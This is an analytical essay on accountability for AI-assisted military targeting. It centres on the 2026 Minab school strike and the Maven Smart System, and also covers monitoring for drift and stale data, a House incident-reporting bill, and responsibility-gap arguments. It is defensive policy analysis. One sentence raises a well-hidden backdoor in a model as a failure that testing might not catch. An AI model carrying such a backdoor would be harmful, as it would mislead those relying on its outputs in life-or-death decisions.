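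A team that wants to avoid a slow review has a reason to choose a lower risk rating or describe its weapon as semi-autonomous. The MOD and DoD could each have a central office re-examine a random sample of these decisions. Even a small sample would discourage teams from choosing ratings they could not defend.

Blame can also make approvers too cautious. An official may face an inquiry if an approved model contributes to a wrongful strike, but probably not if soldiers die because a useful model waited six months for a signature. It would be fairer to require written reasons for refusals and long delays as well as approvals. An official who refuses or delays a model should also state what the unit will use in the meantime, because the alternative to an imperfect ranking model may be a tired analyst sorting through 60 photographs.

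## Tracing responsibility after a failure

Knowing which official approved an AI system is of limited use after a disaster unless investigators can also find out what the system did and how people used its output. The public still does not know these things about the missile strike that destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. American forces had planned the day's strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. No published evidence establishes that AI caused the strike.

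### What the public evidence supports

Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks conflicts, counts at least 157 dead. It identified 123 of them as children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. A wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The school also had its own website. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

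Most of what has been reported about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described a series of small failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Military intelligence still classified the site as a Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. These officials have seen evidence that outsiders have not, but they may have colleagues or offices to protect.

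Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Louis Mosley, its head in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that "responsibility always remains with the military organization", according to International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. The company has an interest in this view, but two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, another person said. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it before the strike.

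In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had recklessly failed to verify it, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials' account emphasises the site's old classification. Both accounts could be true, but investigators would have to look for a years-old entry to check the officials' account and a report that may have been much more recent to check the mission's. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

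The public does not know whether a model ranked the school as a target, what staff saw on their screens or who gave the final approval. Military Times reported in March that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. If Claude ranked the school, DoD or Palantir would have to supply the logs, because Anthropic cannot see how people use Claude on DoD's systems.

The delay in publishing the Minab report is also unusual. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, DoD accepted responsibility and gave details within a month. Officials said in September that the Minab report had been nearly complete for several months. According to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from the partisan site Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections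 at the earliest.

### Six possible points of failure

The offices in this table are inferences from their ordinary duties, because DoD has not publicly held anyone responsible.

| Possible failure | Who would answer for it | Records that investigators would need |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | The Defense Intelligence Agency and Central Command's intelligence staff | The source and date of each entry on the site, and the date of the last check against new images |
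| The model | The programme office for Maven, with its suppliers | The model's version, the data it received and its output, including any ranking |
| The display | The programme office, with Palantir | A copy of what staff saw, including any date shown beside the data |
| Ignored warnings | The managers of the system that held the analyst's note | The note, who received it and what they did |
| Human review | Central Command's targeting staff and lawyers | Who reviewed the target, for how long, what they opened and any objections |
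| The decision to strike | The commander who approved the target | The approval, the evidence presented and the time available |

Outdated intelligence is the explanation with the most support in the reporting. Military Times reports that sources told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. DoD's list of sites that forces must not strike was also out of date, according to Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon office that worked on the list. Bryant told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts had stopped work on it.

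If the model received recent pictures of the playground and still classified the site as military, it made a recognition error. If it received only coordinates and the old label, it had no images to classify, and a better model might have made the same recommendation. Investigators need the original inputs to distinguish these cases. They also need the exact version of the model, because a newer one might give a different answer on the same data.

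The display affects who deserves blame. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, so an old entry could easily look as recent as that morning's drone picture. The reviewers bear more of the blame if the screen clearly showed the entry's date, but the designers bear more if reviewers had to open three menus to find it.

An official told the Associated Press that the analyst's discovery was not made known widely enough, so the people choosing targets may never have seen the 2019 warning. If so, they did not ignore it, and investigators should ask who knew that the two systems were not connected and why nobody fixed this.

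Human review had also become faster and involved fewer people. According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Hegseth had made cuts of about 90% to several teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Their review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether they would have caught the mistake.

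Investigators therefore need records from well before the strike. An inquiry that looks back only to the site's entry into Maven will mostly find analysts and operators who had little time. It could miss the people who cut the review teams or demanded more than 1,000 strikes in a day.

### Monitoring after deployment

Approval tests could easily have missed all of these problems. Testers usually measure a model on one date, with data whose correct answers they know and users who are not preparing for a war. After deployment, the model's surroundings, data and users' behaviour can all change.

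*Performance drift*, such as a fall in recall when snow arrives, can be hard to detect. Suppose the Army's image sorter gets the same results every week as in its test on 10,000 pictures. Analysts can quickly check its 120 flags, but the ten launchers it misses are among the other 9,880 pictures. If analysts checked 500 of those at random, they would probably find no launchers.

An easier method is to add 50 recent pictures of confirmed launchers to the queue every week and count how many the sorter finds. At 90% recall, it should find about 45. The Army could suspend the sorter for a check whenever it finds 40 or fewer. A sorter that still worked properly would fail this test by chance in about one week out of 40. If recall had fallen to 70%, the test would detect the problem in the first week 96% of the time. If recall had fallen only to 80%, the chance of detecting the problem would be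 56% in the first week and 80% within two weeks.

*Stale data* needs a different check, because the model may be working as it did in testing. DoD could keep a site off a strike list until someone has compared its record with a recent image. At 20 minutes a site, checking 1,000 sites would take about 333 hours, or one working day for 42 analysts. That is a modest amount of work for fixed sites that planners can check before a war starts. The analysts should describe each image before they see the old label, because expecting a military base may lead them to see one.

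*Over-reliance* is easiest to measure in exercises. Testers could give reviewers a target file with an old military label and a recent picture of a playground, then count how many object. They could also ask reviewers what they think the software checks for them. Asking this at Central Command might have shown that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

*Thresholds for suspension* should cover single events as well as scores. A strike on a school should trigger an immediate check, because more civilians would die before a statistical pattern emerged. But switching off the model won't fix the problem if staff then build target lists by hand from the same outdated database. After a failure like the one at Minab, it might be better to suspend strikes on every site whose record is older than a set limit. A named official should have the power to order the suspension.

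Monitoring also means checking what the strikes hit. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk concerns "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The campaign reached 13,000 targets within a month. If DoD checked a random 260 of those sites and found no mistakes, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.2% of the targets were wrong, which would still allow for about 150 mistakes. Monitoring works only if someone is responsible for it, and three of the ten project officials GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would do it.

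### The House's plan for reporting incidents

A near miss during the same war involved a much clearer AI error. That spring, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo, then used AI again to write the report. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Officials said there was no single standard for verifying the output of such tools, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost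 Started A War'*.

The House's FY2027 defence bill would create a central programme for reporting such cases within DoD. Under the May text from the House Armed Services Committee, an AI system is involved in a reportable incident if it:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions;
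- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The last condition would probably cover the false report about the ship. It is less certain to cover Minab, because an office could argue that old data, rather than the AI system, caused the harm. The bill also covers vulnerabilities, including a "systemic issue" in an AI system or a related component, so the unconnected database might count as one. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring reports whenever an AI system *contributes* to harm.

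The bill would require the Secretary to choose an official to receive reports, look for trends and issue alerts. The official would decide whether each case needed a response across DoD, within a programme or locally. Only DoD-wide cases would require a written plan for fixing the problem, and proof that any fixes in the plan are in place before use continues. For programme-level cases, the Secretary would coordinate whatever response seemed appropriate, such as retesting or limits on use. The bill specifies no response for local cases.

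Under the bill, members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith without being punished for the report itself. This would have given an analyst with doubts about a target another place to report them. The bill requires "prompt" reports but sets no time limit and does not clearly say who must file them. The programme would include a way to obtain logs and model information, which is useful only if the system kept them. DoD would send Congress an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031, with a classified annex if necessary.

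Another section of the bill would update DoD's rules for AI that supports or influences decisions to use force. According to the committee's summary, the new rules would have to cover auditability and rapid revalidation, which means quickly rechecking that the system still works. Unlike the senior review in Directive 3000.09, they would probably apply to a system like Maven even when a person selects every target.

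None of this had become law by mid-November. The bill the House passed in July included the reporting programme, according to MeriTalk, though its details may differ from the May text. The Senate's attempt to begin debating its own defence bill failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, partly because Democrats objected to the President's military actions involving Iran. It is unclear whether that bill contains an equivalent programme. A separate Senate proposal, S. 5601, would require large suppliers, but not DoD's own units, to report incidents to DoD.

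### Can anyone fairly be blamed?

Even when good records show exactly how a learned system failed, it may be unclear whom to blame. *The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so some of its errors may be nobody's fault. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied this argument to autonomous weapons. The programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the machine's choice, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

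The usual reply is that people chose to field the system, trust it and supervise it. Nobody could have predicted that the sorter would miss a particular launcher, but the Army knew from testing that it missed about one in ten. Artillery officers cannot predict exactly where each shell will land either, but they know roughly how far shells scatter, and they are responsible for firing near a village. Likewise, whoever fielded the sorter is responsible for accepting its error rate, and a supervisor who told analysts to stop checking the bottom of the queue is responsible for that instruction.

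I find the reply convincing for errors of a known kind.

The case for holding someone responsible is weaker when no reasonable test or monitoring would have revealed the failure, such as one caused by a well-hidden backdoor. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, even for errors that person did not cause, so that someone would always be accountable. But this is fair only if that person sees the evidence beforehand and is free to refuse, and it does little good if DoD replaces one official after each disaster and changes nothing else.

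If the officials' account is right, the idea of a responsibility gap does not fit the Minab strike well. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site years earlier, so preventing the strike did not depend on predicting what a model would do. Many people seem to have failed in small ways, and each can blame someone else. That can happen without AI. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

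Minab seems to have involved a simpler gap. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, while Palantir says that this was not its job. Nobody may have been doing it. DoD could have assigned the task in a contract or an order, so it is fair to ask an official why it did not. The United States itself also remains responsible despite this confusion, because international law holds states responsible for the conduct of their armed forces.

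An inquiry can establish the facts without holding anyone accountable. The Army investigated an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, a case in which AI was not the central issue. It recommended no discipline, and an official explained that investigators had looked for facts rather than wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. One of the wounded, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, wants outside investigators.

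The Minab inquiry raises a similar concern about independence. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the investigation into his own command's strike, and the command was reviewing the findings in early July. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said around that time that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.
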